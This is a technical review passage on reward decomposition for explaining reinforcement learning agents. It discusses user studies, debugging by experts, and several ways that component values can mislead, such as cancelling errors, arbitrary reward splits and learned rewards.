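In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people to identify an agent's priorities. In the Highway simulation, a car drives among other traffic and earns rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right-hand lane. The researchers trained four cars with different reward amounts. One earned 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping right. They also trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, with different weights on eating normal pills, power pills and ghosts, and on dying.

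For each pair of rewards, participants had to say which one the agent put first or whether it had no preference. The researchers recruited 164 people online for each game and kept 127 for Highway and 159 for Pac-Man after screening. They divided them among four conditions, which combined two choices:

- whether participants saw reward bars with a still image, or a short video clip without bars
- whether the states came from a random sample of the agent's experience or from HIGHLIGHTS, a method that selects states in which the choice of action makes a large difference to the total value

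| Comparison | Highway | Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|
| Bars instead of clips, random states | p = 0.014 | p < 0.001 |
| Bars instead of clips, selected states | p = 0.018 | p < 0.001 |
| Selected instead of random states, clips only | No significant difference | p = 0.002 |
| Selected instead of random states, with bars | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Reward bars therefore improved the answers in both games. Selecting important states helped only in Pac-Man, and only when there were no bars. The p-values don't measure how large these gains were, and Septon and colleagues give no standardized effect sizes. They do give success rates for two agents whose priorities were hard to tell apart:

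| States and display | Highway car that preferred speed | Pac-Man agent that preferred ghosts |
|---|---|---|
| Random, clips | 18% | 12% |
| Selected, clips | 26% | 30% |
| Random, bars | 44% | 20% |
| Selected, bars | 55% | 31% |

The researchers suggest that showing selected states with the bars helps people more than the bars alone when two priorities are close, but the evidence is weak. For the Highway car, the 95 percent confidence intervals of the two conditions with bars overlap (34 to 54 percent and 41 to 69 percent). For the Pac-Man agent, even the best group did no better than guessing among three answers.

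The task also favoured the bars. The researchers had decided which answers were correct in Pac-Man by watching the agents play and examining their component values, the same values the bars display. A participant could often answer by finding the tallest bar. One wrote that the graph "clearly shows the preference for normal pills". Septon and colleagues suggest that the bars may have suited the task too well.

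Participants could also name the right priority from the bars and still be wrong about what would happen next. The agents learned by HRA's rule, so the bars could show more reward than the agent would collect.

### Showing the rejected action

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, tested a display that contrasts the chosen action with another one. Their method, COViz, forces the Highway car to take its second-best action once, lets the policy continue for seven steps, and shows the result in the same video as the car's actual path. In one study, each of 115 people saw a single type of explanation. In another, 49 people saw three types, each with a different agent. The average share of correct answers about the agents' priorities was:

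| Explanation | 115 people | 49 people |
|---|---|---|
| Clips only | 31% | Not tested |
| Alternative-action videos | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Videos and bars together | 64% | 63% |

In both studies, the combination of videos and bars was significantly better than either alone (p < 0.001), and videos and bars did not differ significantly from each other. The second study always presented the combination last, so practice may have helped, but the first study did not have this problem and gave nearly the same result.

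The combined display also showed reward bars for both actions, while people who saw only the bars got them for the chosen action alone. Some or all of the gain could therefore come from the second set of bars rather than from the video. A condition with both sets of bars and no video would have separated the two effects.

The combination helped participants most, but they didn't much like it. In the second study, 26 of the 49 participants ranked it last and 28 ranked the videos first. One called the combination too confusing. Confidence and satisfaction ratings didn't differ significantly between conditions in either study. A designer who chose a display based on users' preferences could easily pick a less informative one.

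Understanding an agent's strategy may also not be enough to make good decisions about it. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) tested altered game images that show what would have changed an agent's action. The images helped people understand the agents' strategies but didn't help them choose a suitable agent for a task. The paper compares its participants' score for understanding, 50 percent of the maximum, with 60 percent in an earlier study of reward decomposition. The two studies had different participants, so the ranking is only suggestive.

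### Priorities are not conflicts

An agent's priorities describe its behaviour in general, but its objectives can conflict over actions in some states and not others. The driving agent's objectives conflict on the open road but not behind the queue. A participant could correctly answer that the agent puts safety first without knowing in which of these states the objectives conflict.

Two of the displays could not have revealed a conflict at all, because they had bars for only one action:

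| Display | Actions with bars | Objectives with bars |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy game | All four | All six reward components |
| Highway, Septon and colleagues | All five | Lane changes, speed and right-hand lane, but not crashes |
| Pac-Man | Chosen action only | Pills, power pills, ghosts and dying |
| Highway, bars alone, Amitai and colleagues | Chosen action only | Same three as the other Highway study |
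| Highway, bars with videos, Amitai and colleagues | Chosen and second-best | Same three |

Every Highway car lost 3 points for a crash, but crashes had no separate bar, so participants couldn't see a conflict between speed and safety. That is probably the conflict a passenger would care about most.

HIGHLIGHTS can also leave out close conflicts. In Pac-Man, it selected states with a large gap between the total values of the best and second-best actions. In a close conflict that gap is small, like the 0.5 in the open-road example. A summary meant to reveal conflicts would have to select states by the component differences.

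Even with a complete set of bars, a reader needs 18 subtractions to compare the chosen attack in the strategy game with its three alternatives. An RDX would show those differences directly, and an MSX would show only the ones needed to justify the choice. These user studies included neither display, so it's unknown whether they would reduce the mental effort participants reported.

The studies also lacked a condition in which people saw only the total value of each action, so their results don't separate the benefit of splitting the value from the benefit of seeing any values at all. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes such a condition in its test of another method. Participants in that condition learned, for instance, that the average value was 9.84 if the agent went up and 9.66 if it went down.

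A direct test would show people pairs of states with the same total values, where only one state in each pair contains a conflict, and ask which objective, if any, favours the action the policy did not choose. It could compare how well people answer when shown total values, full bars or an RDX. The states without a conflict would prevent someone who reported one everywhere from scoring well.

Software could instead interpret the bars for the user. *TalkToAgent* uses a language model to explain each chart in terms of the system being controlled. Its qualitative evaluation provides some evidence that these explanations are sensible, but doesn't measure whether they improve readers' understanding.

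### Experts looking for faults

The evidence about experts comes from Juozapaitis and colleagues and MacGlashan and colleagues, who used component values to diagnose their own agents. Some of their diagnoses held up well, such as the missing countdown in Lunar Lander, but they don't show how long an equally skilled developer would have needed to find the same fault without the split.

In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021), experts spent about four hours looking for flaws in an agent that played a game built in StarCraft 2. The experts were three developers of the system and two of the agent's main designers. The agent had used the deep version of drQ to learn a separate probability for each way of winning or losing. It planned by predicting the next two states of the game, and the interface displayed these predictions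 as a tree.

The experts began with 13 games that the agent had lost and looked for decisions just before a sudden drop in its predicted chance of winning. They found several clear errors. In one, the agent predicted that a badly damaged base would regain health, which the game doesn't allow. In another, it predicted that the opponent would have soldiers of a type that the opponent had no building to produce.

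The experts recognized these errors in the agent's predictions of the game by comparing the predicted states with the rules. The split values were on the screen, but the experts didn't need them to identify either error. The study had no comparison group, and the participants knew the system unusually well, so it offers little evidence for or against split values as a debugging tool.

A later experiment in the same game suggests that how people review an agent's decisions matters as much as the explanation they see. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested people who knew this kind of game. Everyone had the same full explanation of the agent's reasoning, but one group also followed a review procedure adapted from the US Army. For each decision, they considered what should have happened, what did happen and why, then recorded what they had learned.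 On average, they were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault as the other group.

Anderson and colleagues had left their participants to work out how to use the bars, which may be one reason so few noticed the exaggerated fear. A similar procedure for component values could have people check each bar for an impossible sign, compare it with the reward the agent actually collected, and compare the two best actions on each objective. To test whether the split itself helps experts, researchers could plant known faults in several agents and give every developer such a procedure, but show the component values to only half the developers.

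## When component values mislead

Someone can read a chart of component values correctly and still reach a false conclusion. The values may contain errors that aren't visible in the agent's behaviour. Even exact values depend on how the designer divided the reward and on what the agent does after the action. They also omit when each reward arrives and what in the state produced it.

### Errors that cancel

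In the driving example, a car behind a queue of stationary traffic faces no conflict, because slowing is better for both progress and safety. Suppose the critic's estimates for speeding are 3 points too high on progress and 3 points too low on safety:

| Action | Progress value | Safety value | Composite value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, true and learned | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Speed, true | 3.7 | −1.2 | 2.5 |
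| Speed, learned | 6.7 | −4.2 | 2.5 |

The composite values are exact, so the car still makes the right choice. But an RDX based on the learned values shows slowing as 2.7 worse on progress and 3.2 better on safety, a conflict that doesn't exist. The errors also no longer cancel if the weights change. With a weight of 0.8 on safety, slowing is worth 3.2 and speeding is actually worth 2.74, but the learned value of speeding is 3.34, so the car would speed.

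Training on the total alone doesn't prevent such errors, because adding 3 to one output and subtracting 3 from another leaves the total unchanged. Towers, Du and colleagues encountered this in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024), with a network that predicts each future reward separately. When they trained only the sum of its outputs, the individual predictions didn't converge to the right values, so they gave each output its own target. drQ and SAC-D likewise give each objective its own target, which reduces the problem but can't remove every error from a neural network.

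When one part is calculated by subtracting the others from a known total, its error cancels theirs. In their taxi experiment, Ruggeri and colleagues learned the probabilities of six events and subtracted their sum from 1 to get the probability of a seventh, that the trip had already ended. Their charts label this event "terminated/unknown". The learned probabilities started at zero and tended to stay too low, which made the seventh too high. The seven always added up to 1, so checking the total could not have revealed the error.

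A sign check catches impossible values, like the positive crash values in Lunar Lander, but it can't catch a wrong safety value of −4.2, because that value is possible. The best remedy is to compare each component's prediction with the discounted reward the agent actually collects from it, as MacGlashan and colleagues did for landing. In the example, a tester would have to force the car to speed once and then let the policy continue. If a crash gives a reward of −100 and we ignore discounting, 200 such runs should produce about 2 crashes if the true safety value is −1.2, and about 8 if it is −4.2.

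The test also has to compare similar states, because errors of +3 in some states and −3 in others cancel in an overall average. Each run has to continue to its natural end. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that some of their recorded flights reached the time limit before the craft landed or crashed, which may have made the measured returns inaccurate.

### One total, many splits

Even exact component values depend on which component each part of the reward belongs to. Take two components with weights of 1, and move a term g from the second to the first:

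R_1' = R_1 + g and R_2' = R_2 − g

Adding g to the first component reward and subtracting it from the second leaves the composite reward unchanged, so the composite value and the policy don't change either. But the first component value rises by G(s, a), the expected discounted sum of g after action a, and the second falls by the same amount. In an RDX between actions a and b, the first entry rises by G(s, a) − G(s, b) and the second falls by the same amount, which can create or remove a conflict.

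For example, a company that runs driverless delivery vans might count 95 of the 100 points for a crash as lost working time, and therefore as progress, and only 5 as safety. On the open road, this changes the values as follows:

| Crash penalty | Action | Progress value | Safety value | Composite value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All under safety | Slow | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| All under safety | Speed | 9 | −6.5 | 2.5 |
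| 95 under progress, 5 under safety | Slow | 3.05 | −0.05 | 3 |
| 95 under progress, 5 under safety | Speed | 2.825 | −0.325 | 2.5 |

Under the company's definitions, slowing is better on both objectives and they no longer conflict, although the van drives exactly as before. Neither split is wrong, so a claim that progress and safety conflict is incomplete unless it defines both.

There is one exception. Suppose the moved term has the form

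g = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where Φ, the potential, assigns a number to each state and is zero once the episode has ended. In the discounted sum, each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first, so G(s, a) = −Φ(s) for every action. An RDX doesn't change, because both actions shift equally. The converse also holds: if G is the same for every action in every state, then g must have this form on average, with Φ = −G.

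*Policy invariance under reward transformations* made this form of shaping reward standard. The paper proves that adding such a term preserves the optimal policy, and that other additions may change it. So a shaping reward of this form can't favour one action over another in a correct RDX. If shaping seems to decide a choice, as it did in Lunar Lander, either the reward has a different form or the learned values are wrong.

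A potential can still make a chart of only one action misleading. With Φ = 2 on the open road, moving the term from safety to progress would change the progress value for slowing from 4 to 2 and the safety value from −1 to +1. The positive safety value would look like an error, although the difference between slowing and speeding would not change.

Merging components can hide a conflict, as a single shaping component would in Lunar Lander, but it cannot create one, because an action that is worse on the merged component must be worse on at least one of the original components. Splitting components further isn't always more informative, because anyone can divide a reward r into r + h and −h and choose h to produce a conflict wherever they like.

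The practical solution is to learn a separate value for each reward term that has a clear meaning, and then test several reasonable groupings. Testing them requires no retraining, because a group's value is the sum of its terms' values. A conflict that appears under every grouping is much better evidence than one that depends on which group the designer put the crash penalty in. The same test would be useful for *TalkToAgent*, where the components depend on how a language model rewrites the reward code.

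### New weights, old policy

A designer who changes the weights can see which action the agent would choose next, but not how it would behave after retraining. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of reward models for robots, points out that this is because a change of policy invalidates the old values.

On the open road, raising the progress weight to 1.2 makes speeding worth 4.3 and slowing 3.8. The safety value of −6.5 for speeding applies only if the car goes back to slowing afterwards. A car retrained with this weight might speed on four more stretches of the same kind. If each one adds an independent 5.5 percent risk of crashing, the car's total risk rises from 6.5 percent to about 25 percent.

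If the component values are exact, an agent that always takes the action with the highest reweighted value will get a total return under the new weights at least as high as the old policy's. But its return for safety alone can still be much worse.

Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, train new policies to find out which behaviours support a trade-off. Their method starts with an expert policy that receives the weights as an input:

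1. Run the expert 25 times with the chosen weights, for up to 500 steps each time, with 5 percent random actions.
2. Cut the recordings into overlapping pieces of 20 steps, and use a clustering algorithm to group similar pieces.
3. Train one policy on all the recordings, and a complementary policy for each group with that group left out.
4. Compare the complementary policies' returns on each objective with those of the policy trained on everything.

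HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, gave the clearest results. With equal weights on speed and saving energy, the returns were:

| Training data | Speed | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without group 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without group 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without group 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

On video, the robot took short, slow hops in group 0 and long, fast strides in groups 1 and 2. Removing group 0 made the robot faster and less economical, as expected, and removing group 2 made it slower and more economical. (The paper's discussion reverses the result for group 0, but its table clearly shows the result given here.) Group 1 fits this pattern less well, because removing its fast strides also made the robot faster. Its strides may have been slower than those in group 2, but the paper doesn't compare their speeds.

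Rajapakse and colleagues report a single return for each policy and don't measure how much it would vary across repeated training runs, so small differences mean little. The policy trained on all the recordings also only imitates the expert. In Swimmer, with a weight of 0.25 on speed, it scored 36 percent higher on speed than the expert, while leaving out a group of recordings changed its speed score by at most 28 percent. Each group requires another training run.

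Complementary policies avoid the fixed-policy limit because they have learned from the changed data. But leaving out a behaviour isn't the same as changing the weights. To find out what new weights would do, a designer has to retrain the agent or use a policy that accepts weights as an input, such as the HalfCheetah expert. When the weight on speed rose from 0.25 to 0.75, the expert's speed return rose from 1,033 to 2,442 and its energy return fell from 2,417 to 1,741.

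### When the reward arrives

A safety disadvantage of 5.5 points could come from a sharp bend two seconds ahead or from small risks spread over the next minute. The component value is the same in both cases, but only in the first would a passenger need to react immediately.

Towers and colleagues illustrate this with a drone that can fly down to collect four coins, worth 1 point each, or up to reach a treasure chest worth 4. It would collect one coin on each of the first four steps, or reach the chest on the fourth. With a discount factor of 0.95, going down is worth 3.52 and going up 3.26. Separate values for coins and chests would show what the drone expects to collect, but not that it prefers going down only because it would get most of the points sooner.

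Their solution is a network with one output for each of the next N rewards and another for all later rewards combined. They converted existing Atari agents instead of training new ones, and the converted agents scored nearly as well as the originals in Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man.

Temporal Policy Decomposition, the method that Ruggeri and colleagues tested on the taxi, can divide a value by both objective and time. In one state, the policy moved south, and the researchers compared this with moving east. After moving south, the taxi would most likely pick up its passenger at step 2 and deliver them at step 7, with about a 50 percent chance of running out of fuel at step 6. After moving east, it would refuel first. South briefly had the lower fuel risk, but this advantage disappeared one step later, leaving the two routes about equally risky. South was better because the rewards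 for serving the passenger came sooner and the shorter route required less movement and refuelling.

The method covers only H steps. If every reward is between −1 and 1, the discounted value it leaves out can be as large as γ^H/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and H = 30, that is about 74 out of a possible 100. The omission matters little for the taxi, whose trips are usually over within 30 steps, but could matter a great deal for a machine that runs continuously.

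The largest errors in the taxi test were big enough to reverse a comparison between two actions. Ruggeri and colleagues also didn't test whether people understand the charts. Three objectives over 30 steps give 90 numbers for each action, and participants in the strategy-game study found even 24 bars demanding. Towers and colleagues offer a way to shorten the list by predicting the total for a block of steps, but this loses the exact timing within each block.

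### Which part of the state matters

A low safety value could be due to a cyclist, a wet road or a faulty sensor, and the component value doesn't show which. Saliency maps are meant to identify the cause, but they can mislead too. In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) made saliency maps for an agent that plays Gopher, a game in which a farmer earns points for hitting a gopher and for filling its holes. The map for the value of filling holes highlighted the scoreboard. The score changes because the farmer has filled a hole, so it can't be the cause of the reward.

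Causal state distillation learns a mask for each reward component, which keeps some parts of the game image and hides the rest. Training favours masks that:

- together keep enough information to predict the reward
- keep as little of the image as possible
- overlap as little as possible

The researchers also alter the images to remove traces of the scoreboard, and train the network to respond as it did before. The agent still acts on the full images in one version, R-Mask, and on the masked images in the other, Q-Mask.

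To test R-Mask, Lu and colleagues measured how often the masked images led to the same action as the full image. They also tried a version without the requirements for small, separate masks:

| Game | Masks | Same action | Share of the image kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | Full method | 84.6% | 11% |
| Gopher | Without those requirements | 79.9% | 49% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Full method | 65.8% | 44% |
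| Ms. Pac-Man | Without those requirements | 88.2% | 93% |

The result for Gopher is good, since a tenth of the image was enough to reproduce most decisions. In Ms. Pac-Man, the masks changed the action about a third of the time, so they must have hidden something that mattered. Looser masks changed the action less often, but only because they kept nearly the whole image.

Lu and colleagues also tested both methods in a small grid game with a monster and a treasure, where they knew which coordinates each mask should keep. Over ten runs, the average deviation from the ideal masks was 0.51 for Q-Mask and 1.91 for R-Mask. They count anything below 1 as effective. In the Atari games, they had judged R-Mask's masks clearer, so a mask's clarity is weak evidence that it is correct.

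In Ms. Pac-Man, the masks for ghosts and energy pills often looked alike, because the player can eat a ghost only after eating a pill. This breaks the assumption that each reward has a separate cause in the image. Lu and colleagues call it a violation of additivity, but the two rewards are still additive and their component values are still well defined.

They acknowledge that some of their interpretations are subjective and leave a user study for later. A more direct test is to change one part of the input and recalculate the component values. If removing the cyclist from the car's input raises the safety value of speeding, and removing a parked van doesn't, the cyclist probably matters to that value.

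### Rewards that are not sums

A reward that multiplies progress by a safety factor can't be split by objective, because the average of a product generally isn't the product of the averages. Suppose that half the time progress is 2 and the factor is 0, and the other half progress is 0 and the factor is 1. The reward is always 0, but multiplying the average progress of 1 by the average factor of 0.5 gives 0.5. Even perfectly accurate predictions of the two averages can't recover the true value.

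Ruggeri and colleagues offer an alternative that splits the value by event. The designer lists events so that exactly one occurs at each step and each has a fixed reward r_k. Then

Q(s, a) = Σ_k r_k μ_k(s, a)

where μ_k is the expected discounted number of times event k occurs. In the example, the events could be safe progress, dangerous progress and no progress. The sum is exact even though the reward is a product.

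The events are no longer objectives, though, so differences between them don't directly show that progress and safety conflict. Dangerous progress also has a reward of 0, so it adds nothing to the sum even when it is the main reason the agent earns so little. This would be visible in a chart of how often each event occurs, but not in a chart of the events' values.

### Rewards learned as a single score

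In many systems the reward has no written formula. Researchers show people pairs of behaviours, ask which they prefer, and train a model to give the preferred one a higher score. The model has no predefined components, and even its total score is partly arbitrary. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit the same data equally well, even with unlimited data.

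One option is to learn the components from the total, but this requires a rule for choosing among the possible splits. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) looks for components where pursuing one doesn't also collect another's reward. As *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains, the method also requires each component to be obtainable, which rules out giving the whole reward to one component and nothing to the rest.

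R-Mask also learns its split from the total. In one Gopher state, it predicted 0.83 for hitting the gopher and 0.20 for filling a hole, when the true rewards were 0.8 and 0.15. A learned split can therefore come close to a designer's, but Lu and colleagues had to check by hand which component was which. They could do this because they knew the true rewards, whereas a model trained on preferences has no true rewards to check against. A rule that favours independent components may also select objectives that lead in different directions, so the rule itself could create some of the conflicts it finds.

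Another option is to simplify the score, though this still leaves only one. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, search for a potential that makes a reward easier to read without changing which policies are best. In a ten-by-ten grid with one rewarded square, they disguised the reward with random potentials, and their method recovered something close to the original. Rewards learned from simulated preferences stayed noisy in the grid, and those learned from demonstrations differed even more from the original. Jenner and Gleave conclude that the remaining noise is probably real error in the learned rewards.

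Methods that explain the score without dividing it by objective have similar problems. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) traces a language model's high-scoring answer to training examples whose features combine to match it, and notes that several combinations may match equally well. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, divides a score among the internal parts of the network that produced it. The sizes of these contributions were negatively correlated with how much the score changed when the library replaced each part's activity. Contributions can therefore add up to the correct score and still be a poor guide to what would change it.

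If the designers can still collect data, they could ask people to judge progress, safety and comfort separately, learn a score for each, and add the scores with chosen weights. Each score would still be ambiguous in the way Skalse and colleagues describe, but the designers would have chosen its meaning in advance.
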